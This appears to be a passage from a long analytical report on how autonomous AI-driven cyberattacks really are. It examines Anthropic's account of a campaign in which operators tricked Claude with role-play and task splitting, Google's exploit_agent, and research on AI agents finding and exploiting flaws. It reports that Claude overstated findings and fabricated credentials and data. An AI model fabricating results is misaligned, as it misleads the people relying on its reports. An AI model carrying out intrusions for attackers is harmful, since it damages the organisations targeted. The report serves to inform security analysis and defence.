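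Anthropic's report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours scanning a target, finding a server-side request forgery flaw, writing and testing an exploit, breaking in and exploring the internal systems. A person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploitation. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours logging in to a database with stolen credentials, copying account details, creating a hidden account for later access and sorting the results. A person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

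The human share of the time is the human minutes divided by the human and AI minutes together:

- **Breaking in:** the share is lowest when the person takes two minutes and Claude takes four hours, 2 / (2 + 240), or 0.8%. It is highest when the person takes ten minutes and Claude takes one hour, 10 / (10 + 60), or 14%.
- **Taking data:** the lowest share is 5 / (5 + 360), or 1.4%, and the highest is 20 / (20 + 120), again 14%.

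These extremes combine the fastest reviews with the slowest AI runs, and the slowest reviews with the fastest runs. If quick runs had quick reviews and long runs had long ones, the human share would be 3 to 5 percent in both examples, and Claude's share would be at least 95 percent, more than Anthropic claimed. Therefore, either the published figure is not a share of time, or it includes human work that the examples leave out.

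Counting actions gives a different answer. For the break-in, the report lists 14 actions by Claude and two by a person, which puts Claude's share at 88%. For the database, it lists nine and two, or 82%. Both fall within Anthropic's range, but that may be a coincidence, and the count depends on how finely someone divides the work. "Scans target infrastructure" is a single line but could have taken hundreds of requests. If Claude made a thousand requests and people made six decisions, Claude's share would be over 99%.

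Measured by the escalations that Anthropic names, Claude's share is zero, because a person made the decision each time.

| Measure | Claude's share | People's share |
|---|---|---|
| Time, across both examples | 86 to 99% | 1 to 14% |
| Listed actions, breaking in | 14 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Listed actions, taking data | 9 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Individual requests, if Claude made a thousand and people made six decisions | Over 99% | Under 1% |
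| Named escalations | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Even the last row understates Claude's influence. Claude decided which services to examine, which passwords to try where, and which files looked valuable. Someone with five minutes to review several hours of work has to rely on the summary, which Claude also wrote. The operators made real decisions when they gave approval, but Claude had largely determined what they knew.

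Human time is the most useful measure for estimating how many attacks a group can run. In the two examples together, an operator spent seven to 30 minutes on a target. If that were all the human work involved, one person could supervise 16 to 68 such intrusions in an eight-hour day. The escalations matter more for deciding who is responsible for the attacks, and they point clearly to the operators.

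Counting the time spent building the framework would also change the calculation. If the operators had spent 200 hours on it (an invented figure), that would be nearly seven hours for each of the 30 targets, about as long as Claude worked in the two examples. Claude would be just as autonomous once an attack was running, but it would have saved the group much less labour than the percentage suggests. The saving would grow with each further target, because the group could reuse the framework.

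### No technical indicators

The independent security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, according to *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, an article on the German technology news site heise. Indicators of compromise are traces that attackers leave, such as the addresses of their servers or the fingerprints of their files. Other organisations can search their own records for these traces, and outside researchers can use them to check whether an attack happened as described.

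Beaumont's complaint is fair, because Anthropic notified the authorities and the affected organisations but everybody else had to take its word. Publishing indicators would still not have settled the dispute about autonomy, because a victim's server doesn't record whether a person or a model decided to send each request. To check the 80 to 90 percent figure, researchers would need extracts from Claude's logs showing when the operators stepped in.

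Daniel Card, another researcher quoted by heise, called the announcement a "marketing stunt". Anthropic has a commercial interest, since its report recommends that security teams use AI for defence. But the report also discloses that spies tricked Claude into helping them and that Claude made things up, which would be unusual in marketing. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to ask for the logs, but it isn't evidence that the account is false.

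### Why would Claude comply for attackers?

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time, while other users got flattery, refusals and nonsense.

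Anthropic gave the 90% as the AI's share of the work, but Tentler treats it as a success rate. By Anthropic's account, Claude often did not give the attackers what they wanted, since most of the targets stayed secure and some of the results were false.

XBOW's agent had already found hundreds of flaws in live websites without approval of each step. The software around the model may explain much of the difference between Tentler's experience and that of XBOW and the attackers. AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* describes tests of Incalmo, a toolkit for language models. Models using it fully compromised five of ten test networks and partly compromised four more, but without it they failed almost completely. Someone typing requests into a chat window could therefore find a model useless for hacking while a group with a good framework gets results from the same model.

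Tentler has a stronger point about refusals, since a model that refuses to help is useless however good the framework is. The role-play and harmless-looking jobs plausibly explain how the group avoided refusals. Seun Ajao, an AI lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought the splitting of tasks was one of the details that "ring true", but that the story as a whole was probably overstated.

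### Was Claude directing the attack or carrying out steps?

The computer scientist Toby Murray objected that the AI's role in the attack was unclear, and the wording of Anthropic's report supports him. According to one paragraph, the framework used Claude "as an orchestration system" that divided attacks into tasks for other copies of Claude. The next paragraph describes Claude as an "execution engine within a larger automated system" that acted on the operators' instructions, while "orchestration logic" tracked progress and managed the move from one phase to the next.

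If Claude orchestrated the attack, it planned much of the work. If ordinary code did, Claude carried out steps in an order people had programmed, and more of the work was automated than autonomous. Both descriptions could be partly true, because one copy of Claude may have planned the work within a phase while fixed code decided when the phase ended.

In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation a "hybrid model", closer to "advanced automation than true autonomy". She thought existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar savings. That is probably true of scanning and password testing, which hackers automated long ago. It is less convincing for reading an unfamiliar company's documents and deciding which were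 worth stealing, because a script can search for a word like "confidential" but can't judge whether a design is valuable.

Critics also object that the tools were ordinary. Anthropic agrees, reporting that the group relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Beaumont said that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here", and Ars Technica compared the advance to the one brought by older tools such as Metasploit. The use of ordinary tools affects how original and how dangerous the campaign was, but not whether people or the AI did the work.

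Ars Technica also asked how useful the automation was when so few attacks succeeded. Anthropic published neither the cost of the campaign nor a comparison with human hackers, so outsiders can't tell whether a human team would have done better. Even with a low success rate, automation can be worthwhile if each attempt takes an operator half an hour.

### Claude's false results

According to the full report, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. In the shorter post, Anthropic says only that Claude "occasionally hallucinated credentials" or claimed to have extracted secret information that was actually public, so people who read only the post would not learn how often Claude exaggerated. In both documents, Anthropic calls the problem an obstacle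 to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Anthropic therefore never claimed that the campaign was fully autonomous. Critics who rejected that idea had misunderstood the company's claim, though phrases such as "without substantial human intervention" made that misunderstanding more likely.

The false results also cast doubt on the times in the examples. Anthropic writes that the false results required "careful validation of all claimed results", but a person who approves an attack after two minutes has little time to check anything carefully. The framework did some of the checking automatically. It confirmed exploits by having the target's system contact a machine the attackers controlled, and it could test a stolen password by logging in with it. No such test exists for whether a document is secret or important. Either people spent more time checking than the examples include, or they sometimes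 acted on unchecked results.

### Later evidence

MITRE has added the campaign to ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The entry describes agents that carried out operations "with minimal human involvement" at about 30 organisations, and lists techniques from scanning to creating a hidden account. It is useful to defenders who plan their work around the catalogue, but it does not independently confirm Anthropic's report, because its descriptions closely follow the report's examples and nearly all of them cite a single reference.

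Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) returns to the case and covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that the way of working it described in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. In one case, criminals extracted over 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic attributes "nearly all of the work" to AI agents but this time gives no percentage.

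These cases make the 2025 account more believable, although the same company reported them. Beaumont's criticism applies less to the new report, which names the malware of a Russian espionage group and has a section for indicators of compromise.

The meaning of "in the loop" had shifted by then. In most of the 2026 operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, but humans "remained in the loop by setting the targets of attacks and reviewing exfiltration" (the removal of stolen data). GTG-1002's operators did both and also approved exploitation and the use of stolen credentials, yet in 2025 Anthropic had distinguished them from attackers who were still in the loop. A reader who compared only the phrases would conclude that human control had increased, when the operations had probably become more automated.

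### Google's "without a human in the loop"

In September 2026, Google reported that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that this had changed. The group's researchers had found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system that connects several language models. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, works out what flaw the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it.

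Google wrote that attackers had used such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop" (quoted in Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google claimed less human involvement than Anthropic did, but for a smaller part of an attack. Anthropic described a whole operation, from reconnaissance to theft, in which people approved the main steps, while Google described only the part from patch to break-in, with no human approval.

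| Job | GTG-1002 | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People | Probably people, since victim data pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites |
| Finding the flaw | Claude | The AI system, guided by the vendor's patch |
| Approving the exploit | People | Nobody |
| Working inside the network | Claude, with human approvals | Unclear, though the server held scripts for it |
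| Choosing what to steal | Claude proposed and people approved | Unclear |

Otto's article describes an attack "run end-to-end" by AI, with no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion", but the sentence he quotes from Google mentions only discovery and exploitation. The server also held stolen data and scripts that a person could have run by hand to explore networks, guess passwords and install webshells (small programs that let an attacker control a web server).

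The Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee was more specific in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), calling it the first case Google had identified in which an attacker used language models to automate finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to gain access. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described a system set up to attempt a break-in "without a person steering each step". His description is the most careful of these because he doesn't claim that people were absent from the whole operation or that the attempts succeeded.

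Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, according to Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, although a statement with the report said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". A comment in the system's configuration file described the system as a "pilot", according to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. Another comment explained where to enter the keys for the language models, so a person had to set up the system. This is consistent with Google's account, because setting up a system in advance is different from approving its attacks.

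The flaws were also n-days, so "vulnerability discovery" here was much easier than searching for unknown flaws. Google suggests that attackers may prefer exploiting n-days for that reason (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). A system that runs continuously also leaves deployers less time to install the patch.

Jeff Sims, a practitioner quoted by AI Risk Explorer, said that human reasoning still controlled the key decisions in GTG-1002, but predicted that machines would soon make those too. According to Google, exploit_agent has removed the approval before exploitation, one of the approvals that GTG-1002's operators kept. The way attackers choose targets may also be changing. Information Age reported that attackers used language models to compile target lists for a campaign against users of the print management software PaperCut. The campaign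 began four days after the software's flaws became public and reached hundreds of organisations.

Most of the other tools in Google's report automate separate steps of an intrusion. Attackers now use one of them, HexStrike AI, in real intrusions. In 2025, heise described it as still needing intensive human intervention and expertise. Google expects future versions of such tools to bring "reduced human involvement", which implies that people still take part in these operations.

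## What is new in a "novel" AI hacking result

"Novel" has at least five meanings in claims about AI hacking, and people often use it without choosing one. For example, the exploit_agent system that Google found wrote its own exploits for flaws that vendors had already patched, so only the exploits could have been new.

| What is new | Example with Bramley's search box | How to check |
|---|---|---|
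| The flaw, because nobody had reported it | An AI system finds the flaw in 2023 | Ask the vendor and search the CVE catalogue |
| The class of flaw | An AI system finds the first SQL injection flaw in any program, before anyone has described the class | Ask specialists and search the literature |
| The exploit, because there was no public one to copy | An AI system writes a working exploit from the CVE entry alone | Search for public exploits and read the system's logs |
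| The material, because the model's training data did not contain it | A model whose training data ends in December 2023 exploits the flaw in May 2024 | Compare the dates, or test the model on something nobody has published |
| The capability, because existing tools lack it | An AI system finds the flaw after sqlmap has tested the same page and missed it | Run the tools on the same target |

A result can be new in one of these ways but not in the others. Post-cutoff benchmarks use material that is new to the model but already public. An old-fashioned scanner can find an unreported SQL injection flaw without doing anything scanners could not do before.

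The meanings overlap in one case. If nobody has reported a flaw, there is normally no public exploit for it, so any exploit is new by default. This newness is weak evidence of skill, because the exploit may be a textbook string like the one Ana typed into Bramley.

### The website test of February 2024

Two months before their one-day paper, the Illinois researchers tested agents on sandboxed websites they had built with 15 planted flaws (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*). They asked an agent to hack the sites without saying which flaw to look for. The agent had a browser, a command line, a code interpreter, six public documents about web hacking and ten minutes per attempt. With GPT-4, it exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73.3%) at least once in five attempts, and 42.7% of individual attempts succeeded. GPT-3.5 exploited one flaw, and eight open-source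 models exploited none.

The flaws were not new, because the researchers had planted them using well-known classes of vulnerability. GPT-4 succeeded in every attempt at the simple SQL injection and at cross-site request forgery, and Fang and colleagues suspected that both appeared many times in its training data, because teachers often use them as examples. Single attempts succeeded 85% of the time on flaws the researchers rated easy, 43% on medium ones and 8% on hard ones. GPT-4 may have done best on the attacks it had read about most, but harder attacks also take more steps, so either or both could explain the pattern.

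The paper is good evidence that GPT-4 had a capability that other language models of the time lacked. Fang and colleagues compared the agent's cost, $9.81 per website, with about $80 for a human analyst. They did not compare the agent with the programs that testers already used for this work.

The researchers then tried the agent on about 50 live websites. They left out static sites and sites built from secure templates, and looked for older ones that seemed unmaintained. The agent found one cross-site scripting flaw, on a site that recorded no personal information. The researchers could not find the site's creator to report the problem. Probably nobody had reported this flaw before, which would make it the only one in the paper that was new in that sense. One flaw in about 50 sites chosen for their likely weakness is a modest result, and it is hard to judge without a scanner's results on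 the same sites.

### Rohlf's objection

Before criticising the one-day paper, Rohlf objected to this one in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). He pointed out that sqlmap and Burp, a widely used toolkit for testing websites, can discover and exploit the same kinds of flaw by brute force, and that the paper never mentions them. He argued that without a comparison to such tools, nobody can judge whether the agent gives attackers an advantage.

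Rohlf's best example is the "blind" SQL injection, which Fang and colleagues presented as one of their most complex attacks. The website returns no useful error messages, so the attacker must infer the database's contents from small differences in how the site behaves. Rohlf recalled that testers were automating this more than 15 years earlier, for instance by telling the database to pause and watching for the delay. He also thought it strange to count password guessing as a success, because it requires a good list of passwords but no intelligence.

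The objection covers less of the result than it seems to. sqlmap handles only SQL injection, which accounts for three of GPT-4's 11 successes, and a password-guessing program could have achieved a fourth. Burp covers more types of vulnerability, but Rohlf did not report testing it. He is an experienced practitioner, and his conclusion that existing tools do as well or better at much lower cost is plausible, but he had no more data on that comparison than the researchers did. He also acknowledged that the agent needed about as many actions as he would expect from traditional tools, or slightly fewer.

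The agent did do some things that a person would have to do when using a collection of specialised tools. It decided which class of flaw to try, gave up on attacks that failed, and used the result of one step in the next. In one task it extracted the structure of a database, picked out a username and password, and logged in with them. The attacks were old, but a single program that could choose among them and link them was at least unusual in early 2024.

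Rohlf noticed that GPT-4 read a website's source code in one example. If the agent could see code that runs on the server, a fair comparison would give the scanners the same access. But he goes too far when he writes that the cross-site scripting flaw on the live website was not exploitable. Fang and colleagues wrote only that they had found no concrete harm, and an attacker may be able to run a script even on a site that stores nothing worth stealing.

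The researchers soon changed how they described the test. In February, they called the sandboxed sites "real websites". By April, Fang and colleagues were writing that earlier work on autonomous hacking had involved only "toy" capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs to find hidden text. Zhu and colleagues later applied that description to the February websites by name.

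### The scanners that scored zero

The teams paper included the kind of baseline that Rohlf had asked for. ZAP and Metasploit exploited none of the 14 flaws tested, while the team of agents exploited 42% of them when allowed five attempts at each. The comparison is not decisive, because the two scanners were poorly suited to the test.

Metasploit is mainly a library of ready-made exploits for known flaws. If nobody had added exploits for these 14 flaws, most of them in fairly obscure web programs, Metasploit had to score close to zero, which would show only that the researchers had picked flaws outside its library. ZAP is a better choice because it probes unfamiliar websites, but its main job is to report possible flaws, and the researchers counted only completed exploits. They gave the agents a user account where an attack needed one, but do not say whether ZAP could log in too.

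sqlmap, the first tool Rohlf had named, took part as a member of the team instead of as a competitor. Three of the 14 flaws were SQL injection, and the team failed on one of those. The 42% fits six flaws out of 14, so sqlmap could have been responsible for at most two of the six. Even if it was, the team exploited at least four flaws that ZAP and Metasploit had missed. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the agents could do something these two scanners could not do on their own. It does not show that they beat the best available tools, since the researchers tested neither sqlmap alone nor Burp.

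A fairer comparison would give every system the same flaws, accounts and time, and score finding and exploiting separately. It would also include the team without sqlmap. PentesterLab (2026), a site that teaches web security, describes a small test closer to this. Eddie Zhang tried several AI-assisted approaches on a flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses, before anyone had published an entry, a patch or an article about it, so no tool could look up the answer. Semgrep, a conventional tool that searches source code for risky patterns, missed the flaw, as did an autonomous AI agent called Strix after almost 12 hours. A single flaw isn't enough to rank the tools.

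People have often run conventional tools on real software for years, which provides another kind of baseline. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that in 2025 AI systems began finding real bugs in production software that traditional methods had missed. Google's Big Sleep had already found a flaw in the database program SQLite that the existing automated tests had not caught. In cases like these, the people using the conventional tools had good reason to set them up well, so the evidence is more convincing than a baseline score of zero reported by researchers who wanted their own agent to win.

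### Heelan's search of the Linux kernel

In the February test, the agent worked alone on old flaws. Sean Heelan's project with OpenAI's o3, published in May 2025, involved a flaw that nobody had reported, but a person did much of the work.

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan reports that eight of 100 runs found CVE-2025-37778, a flaw he had already discovered by hand and was using as a test. People often misreport how reliable o3 was. Happe, for example, gives eight in 100 as the success rate for CVE-2025-37899, the new flaw.

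Both are use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. For the first test, Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of the kernel's file-sharing code, enough to understand the flaw he already knew about. Besides the eight correct runs, he counted 66 in which o3 found nothing wrong and 28 false reports. These add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs.

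Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 about 12,000 lines of code, again 100 times. Only one run found the flaw he knew about. One of the other reports described a similar flaw that was new to him. Two connections can share one login session, and if one logs off, the kernel releases the user's record while the other connection may still be reading it. An attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's memory.

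So the discovery was much less reliable than the 8% suggests. Heelan put the ratio of useful to useless reports at about 1 to 50. If o3 finds the new flaw in one run out of 100 on average, another 100 runs would have a 63% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

Heelan chose the code, named the class of flaw and recognised the one good report among the bad ones. But he did not know that the second flaw existed, and o3 had no tools, only the text he sent it. The report also made him realise that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate. He had suggested that the program erase its reference to the memory after releasing it, but a second connection could still access the memory between those two steps. When he went back to the first 100 runs, he found that o3 had pointed this out in some reports and made the same mistake as him in others.

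The flaw was therefore new, and the model can't have read about it, although the Linux code is public and was probably in the model's training data. Heelan's prompt named the flaw's class, and he reported no exploit for it. He considered language models closer to a human code reviewer than to any earlier program for analysing software, but he did not run those programs on the same code. "A person using an AI model found an unreported flaw" describes the result better than "AI found a zero-day", and is almost as impressive.

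### Does AI find new classes of flaw?

A reader commenting on Schneier's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026) dismissed the results as "just instances in existing classes by a random process" and thought a database and some rules could do the same.

The first half of that complaint is largely right for 2025. Happe reviewed reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on how attackers misused their models. The attackers used the models to work faster, not to create new methods of attack. The reports cover only misuse the companies noticed, but a company has little reason to hide an interesting case.

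In *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, an analysis for the security company Securin, Verma (2026) sorted 186 flaws credited to AI into existing classes and compared them with all 40,323 CVEs published so far that year. Memory corruption made up about half of the classifications for the AI-credited flaws (Verma gives both 50.1% and 57.7%), compared with 18% for the whole catalogue. Injection flaws such as SQL injection made up only about 4%, compared with more than 20% overall.

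Verma concludes that AI does more than speed up what people already do. The mix of flaw types is certainly different, but the choice of targets could explain much of the difference. Memory corruption is common in operating systems and browsers, which companies have targeted with their best models, and rare in the small web programs that produce so many injection flaws. The method also can't detect a new class of flaw, because it assigns every flaw to an existing class.

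Exploits are a separate matter. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) asked agents to exploit an unreported flaw that another of his agents had found in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. He set up six scenarios that combined modern protections and other restrictions with goals such as opening a command line or writing a file. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits, and GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six.

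Heelan is unusually careful about what was new. The agents used known gaps in the protections, as human specialists usually do, rather than finding new general ways to defeat them. The complete exploits were new, but he notes that this is true by definition because nobody had known of the flaw. In the hardest task, GPT-5.2 had to write a file with the usual routes blocked by the protections, and did so by linking seven function calls through the code that runs when a program exits. Heelan had never seen this approach and could not find it described online, but he suspected that some professionals know it and have never written it down. If so, the technique would not be new to the field, even though it would be missing from the training data.

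He also warned that QuickJS is far simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. Anthropic's later results with Claude Mythos Preview on Firefox removed much of the doubt this raised.

The strongest evidence of new techniques comes from *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026). James Kettle, director of research at the security company PortSwigger, built a system to invent "desync" attacks. Many websites have a front-end server that passes different visitors' requests to a back-end server over one shared connection. If an attacker sends a request that the two servers divide differently, the leftover part can attach to the next visitor's request, and the attacker sometimes receives replies meant for other people. Kettle chose these attacks because he has worked on them for four years and could tell an original idea from an old one.

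He needed that expertise. When he simply asked a model for novel techniques, many of the answers resembled his own published work. Even the best were not original, but they were obscure enough to fool someone new to the subject. A non-specialist's claim of novelty is therefore weak evidence, even if it is sincere.

Kettle got better results by cutting 138 technical standards into about 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences and asking an AI model for ideas based on each. This produced 30,000 distinct requests, which ordinary code then tested on websites whose owners permit such research. About 700 targets were vulnerable. The most productive idea came from a sentence about a format that servers use in replies. Labelling a request with that format confused several kinds of server and exposed more than 200 websites. Kettle, a leading expert in the field, writes that he would never have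 paid much attention to that sentence.

These requests were new techniques within a known class. While analysing the successful attacks, the AI also suggested that servers use the same code to read requests and replies, so an attacker might be able to misuse any feature meant for replies by putting it in a request. Kettle named this Shared-Parser Confusion, and PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) calls it "a genuinely new class of vulnerability". Kettle found an earlier study of the Apache web server that partly overlaps with it, but its author had not extended the idea to other servers.

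Kettle thinks that neither he nor the AI would have found the general connection without the other. The AI made it only some of the time, and Kettle recognised its importance and confirmed it. The AI was good at small connections but struggled with larger ones that he could see. PortSwigger sells testing products that draw on this research, so it has an interest in the result, but Kettle released the system for others to examine.

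He also tested directly whether a model can produce an idea that was not in its training data. He had invented, but never published, a way to detect whether a front-end server alters a request. Servers reject a header (a line of information attached to a request) above a certain length. If a header containing an unusual character reaches the limit sooner than expected, the front-end must have replaced that character with something longer.

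At first the best models never came up with this method. When Kettle narrowed the question, they did so 5% of the time. Giving them one of his related techniques as a hint lowered the rate to zero, because they copied the wrong part of it. With newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the same hint raised the rate to 30%. The test covers only one technique, and a specialist chose the question. But because the method was unpublished, the result does not depend on a stated knowledge cutoff, and it suggests that models' ability to invent techniques is improving quickly.

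The reader on Schneier's blog was right that most AI findings are new instances of old classes of flaw, but wrong to treat that as a limit on what AI can do. The claim "No intelligence required" is also hard to reconcile with the fact that databases, rules and fuzzing missed many of these flaws for decades.

### Why new instances matter to defenders

Attackers need a flaw that works and don't care whether it belongs to a new class, as Zhu and colleagues' example of the Microsoft hack showed. Human researchers rarely discover new classes either, so dismissing new instances of known classes would mean dismissing most of their work too.

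One more instance of a known class of flaw can threaten a lot of damage, as the Java flaw of November 2026 shows. *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the security company Calif found it with an OpenAI model. The flaw is memory corruption, one of the oldest classes, in the code Java uses to decode a common text format. A researcher needed about an hour to find it and two more to develop an exploit, at a cost of under $200. Attackers could have used it against Keycloak, a login system used by organisations from NASA to UnitedHealthcare. Even the flaw Otto found as a complete beginner was in a plugin running on more than 40,000 websites.

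A month earlier, an OpenAI model had found a flaw in PHP, the language behind much of the web. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, called it one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI to date. Booth (2026), in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*, reported that details leaked while people were still installing the patch and that attempted attacks surged. Defenders then have to know which versions are affected and how to fix them, and knowing that the flaw is original doesn't help with either.

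Verma's figures also support this, though less strongly than the article suggests. Of 185 flaws credited to AI, 29 (16%) had a public exploit, compared with 4% of all CVEs from 2026. That is 3.8 times the overall rate, not the five times Verma claims. Attackers had exploited four of the 185, about four times the overall rate, but four cases are too few for a precise comparison. Google likewise found that AI-discovered flaws are more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*. Companies tend to use AI on important software and publicise the serious results, which would raise all these figures even if AI were not especially good at finding dangerous flaws.

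New classes of vulnerability still deserve separate attention, because one idea can expose many programs and existing scanners do not check for it. Defenders can respond to a new instance by installing a patch, but a new class means they have to recheck software. Kettle's work on Shared-Parser Confusion may make this necessary for web servers.

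## Claims to be the first

Almost every claimed first in AI hacking has qualifiers. Some limit the claim to *known*, *public* or *documented* cases. Others specify whether it happened in a test or in the wild, or whether the AI system found a flaw, exploited it or only assisted a person.

Each qualifier excludes some possible predecessors. Suppose a security firm's agent finds the Bramley flaw in 2023, and the firm announces "the first publicly known case of an AI agent finding an unreported flaw in library software". A journalist who needs a shorter headline has to cut something:

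| Words removed | What would now disprove the claim |
|---|---|
| "publicly known" | An earlier case that a company or spy agency kept secret |
| "agent" | An earlier case in which a programmer pasted code into a chatbot |
| "unreported" | A test on a flaw that was already in the CVE catalogue |
| "in library software" | An earlier find in any software at all |

Removing a qualifier from a claim to be the first makes the claim stronger and easier to disprove. Removing "publicly known" also makes it impossible to confirm, because nobody can search everyone's secret records. Adding qualifiers makes a claim weaker and harder to disprove, and with enough of them almost anything is a first. A useful check is whether the cases they exclude differ from the claimed first in a way that matters.

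### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

Big Sleep is an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In November 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep had found a flaw in the database program SQLite. The team believed this was "the first public example" of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used real-world software. Memory-safety flaws let a program read or write memory it should not touch.

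As a starting point, the researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code, with the trivial ones removed, and asked it to look for related problems that the programmers might have missed. In the successful run, the agent tried to adapt an existing test, found that the test needed a missing component, and switched to another one. It then crashed the program through a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. SQLite uses −1 as a special marker in a field that normally holds a column number, and one function treated the marker as an ordinary number and wrote outside its reserved memory.

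The team called the result "likely exploitable" but published only an input that crashed the program, so "exploitable" was an expert judgement.

SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day Google reported it, before the faulty code had appeared in an official release. The technology site ITPro nevertheless reported the claim as the first time an AI tool had found an unknown bug "in the wild", a phrase Lyons also used in The Register. No attacker could have used this flaw against an official release, so it was not in the wild in the practitioners' sense.

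Several other finds from 2024 compete with Google's claim:

| Earlier find | What the AI did | Qualifier that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Alfredo Ortega's flaw in OpenBSD, found in April and published in June | Helped Ortega find it | Unclear |
| ZeroPath's flaws in AI platforms and open-source projects, found from July | Found them as part of a commercial tool | Probably "memory-safety" |
| Team Atlanta's bug in SQLite, found during a DARPA contest | Found and patched it | "Exploitable" |
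| A flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, found by Google's own fuzzing team | Wrote or improved the programs used for fuzzing | "AI agent" |
| Protect AI's flaws in Python projects, announced in October | Found more than a dozen | "Memory-safety" |

Team Atlanta has the strongest rival claim. Its *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* explains that the team entered its system without knowing the contest would involve SQLite. Team member Hanqing Zhao told Georgia Tech that the achievement was "entirely autonomous, without any human intervention". Google's researchers credited this result and chose SQLite because of it, hoping to find something more serious. Team Atlanta's bug made the program follow an address that points nowhere, which usually causes only a crash. Google's claim to be first therefore depends heavily on the word "exploitable". The distinction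 is reasonable because an attacker can do much more with a flaw that corrupts memory than with one that only crashes a program.

Ortega's objection is harder to settle. He called Google's claim "an honest mistake" by researchers who "just needed to Google it", as quoted in Kowatek's *Google Researchers Claim First Vulnerability Found Using AI*, a repost from Infosecurity Magazine. His find would disprove the claim only if the OpenBSD flaw was an exploitable memory-safety flaw and his software counts as an agent.

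He also pointed to the OpenSSL flaw, which BetaNews' *Google calls the AI fuzz to find vulnerabilities* describes as one of 26 vulnerabilities that Google's team reported after using AI to write and improve fuzzing programs. The AI wrote part of the search tool but did not inspect the code and choose its next step as Big Sleep did. The flaw should therefore count when dating the first serious flaw found with AI's help, but not the first found by an AI agent.

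When The Register asked about Protect AI's finds, a Google spokesperson said that Google's claim was about memory-safety flaws and that Protect AI's tool found different types of bugs. According to Lyons, the spokesperson said Big Sleep had discovered "the first unknown exploitable memory-safety issue" in widely used software. This restatement left out "public" and "AI agent", so taken literally it means that no human researcher had ever found such a flaw.

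Google was more modest about how Big Sleep compared with older methods. Its researchers ran a conventional fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw, but acknowledged that the fuzzer was poorly suited to database commands. SQLite's regular fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because one set-up left out the relevant component and another used an older version of the code. The team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be "at least as effective" as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

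The headlines left out most of these limits. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Big Sleep AI model sets world first* (2024) keeps only the name of the program, and the headline that Kowatek reposted describes the find as the first vulnerability found using AI. Google's post contradicts that headline by crediting Team Atlanta.

In 2025, Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw, one that Google's *A summer of security* describes as known only to attackers. Such a flaw is much closer to what most people understand by "zero-day" than a flaw in unreleased code is.

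### Vulnhuntr's earlier claim

About two weeks before Google's announcement, the security company Protect AI presented Vulnhuntr, a tool that uses a language model to search Python code. Protect AI's *Vulnhuntr* page advertises the "World's first autonomous AI-discovered 0day vulnerabilities". Dan McInerney, one of the tool's two developers, was slightly more careful, saying in Claburn's *Open source LLM tool primed to sniff out Python zero-days* that "as far as our research can tell" this was the first time language models had found zero-days "in the wild".

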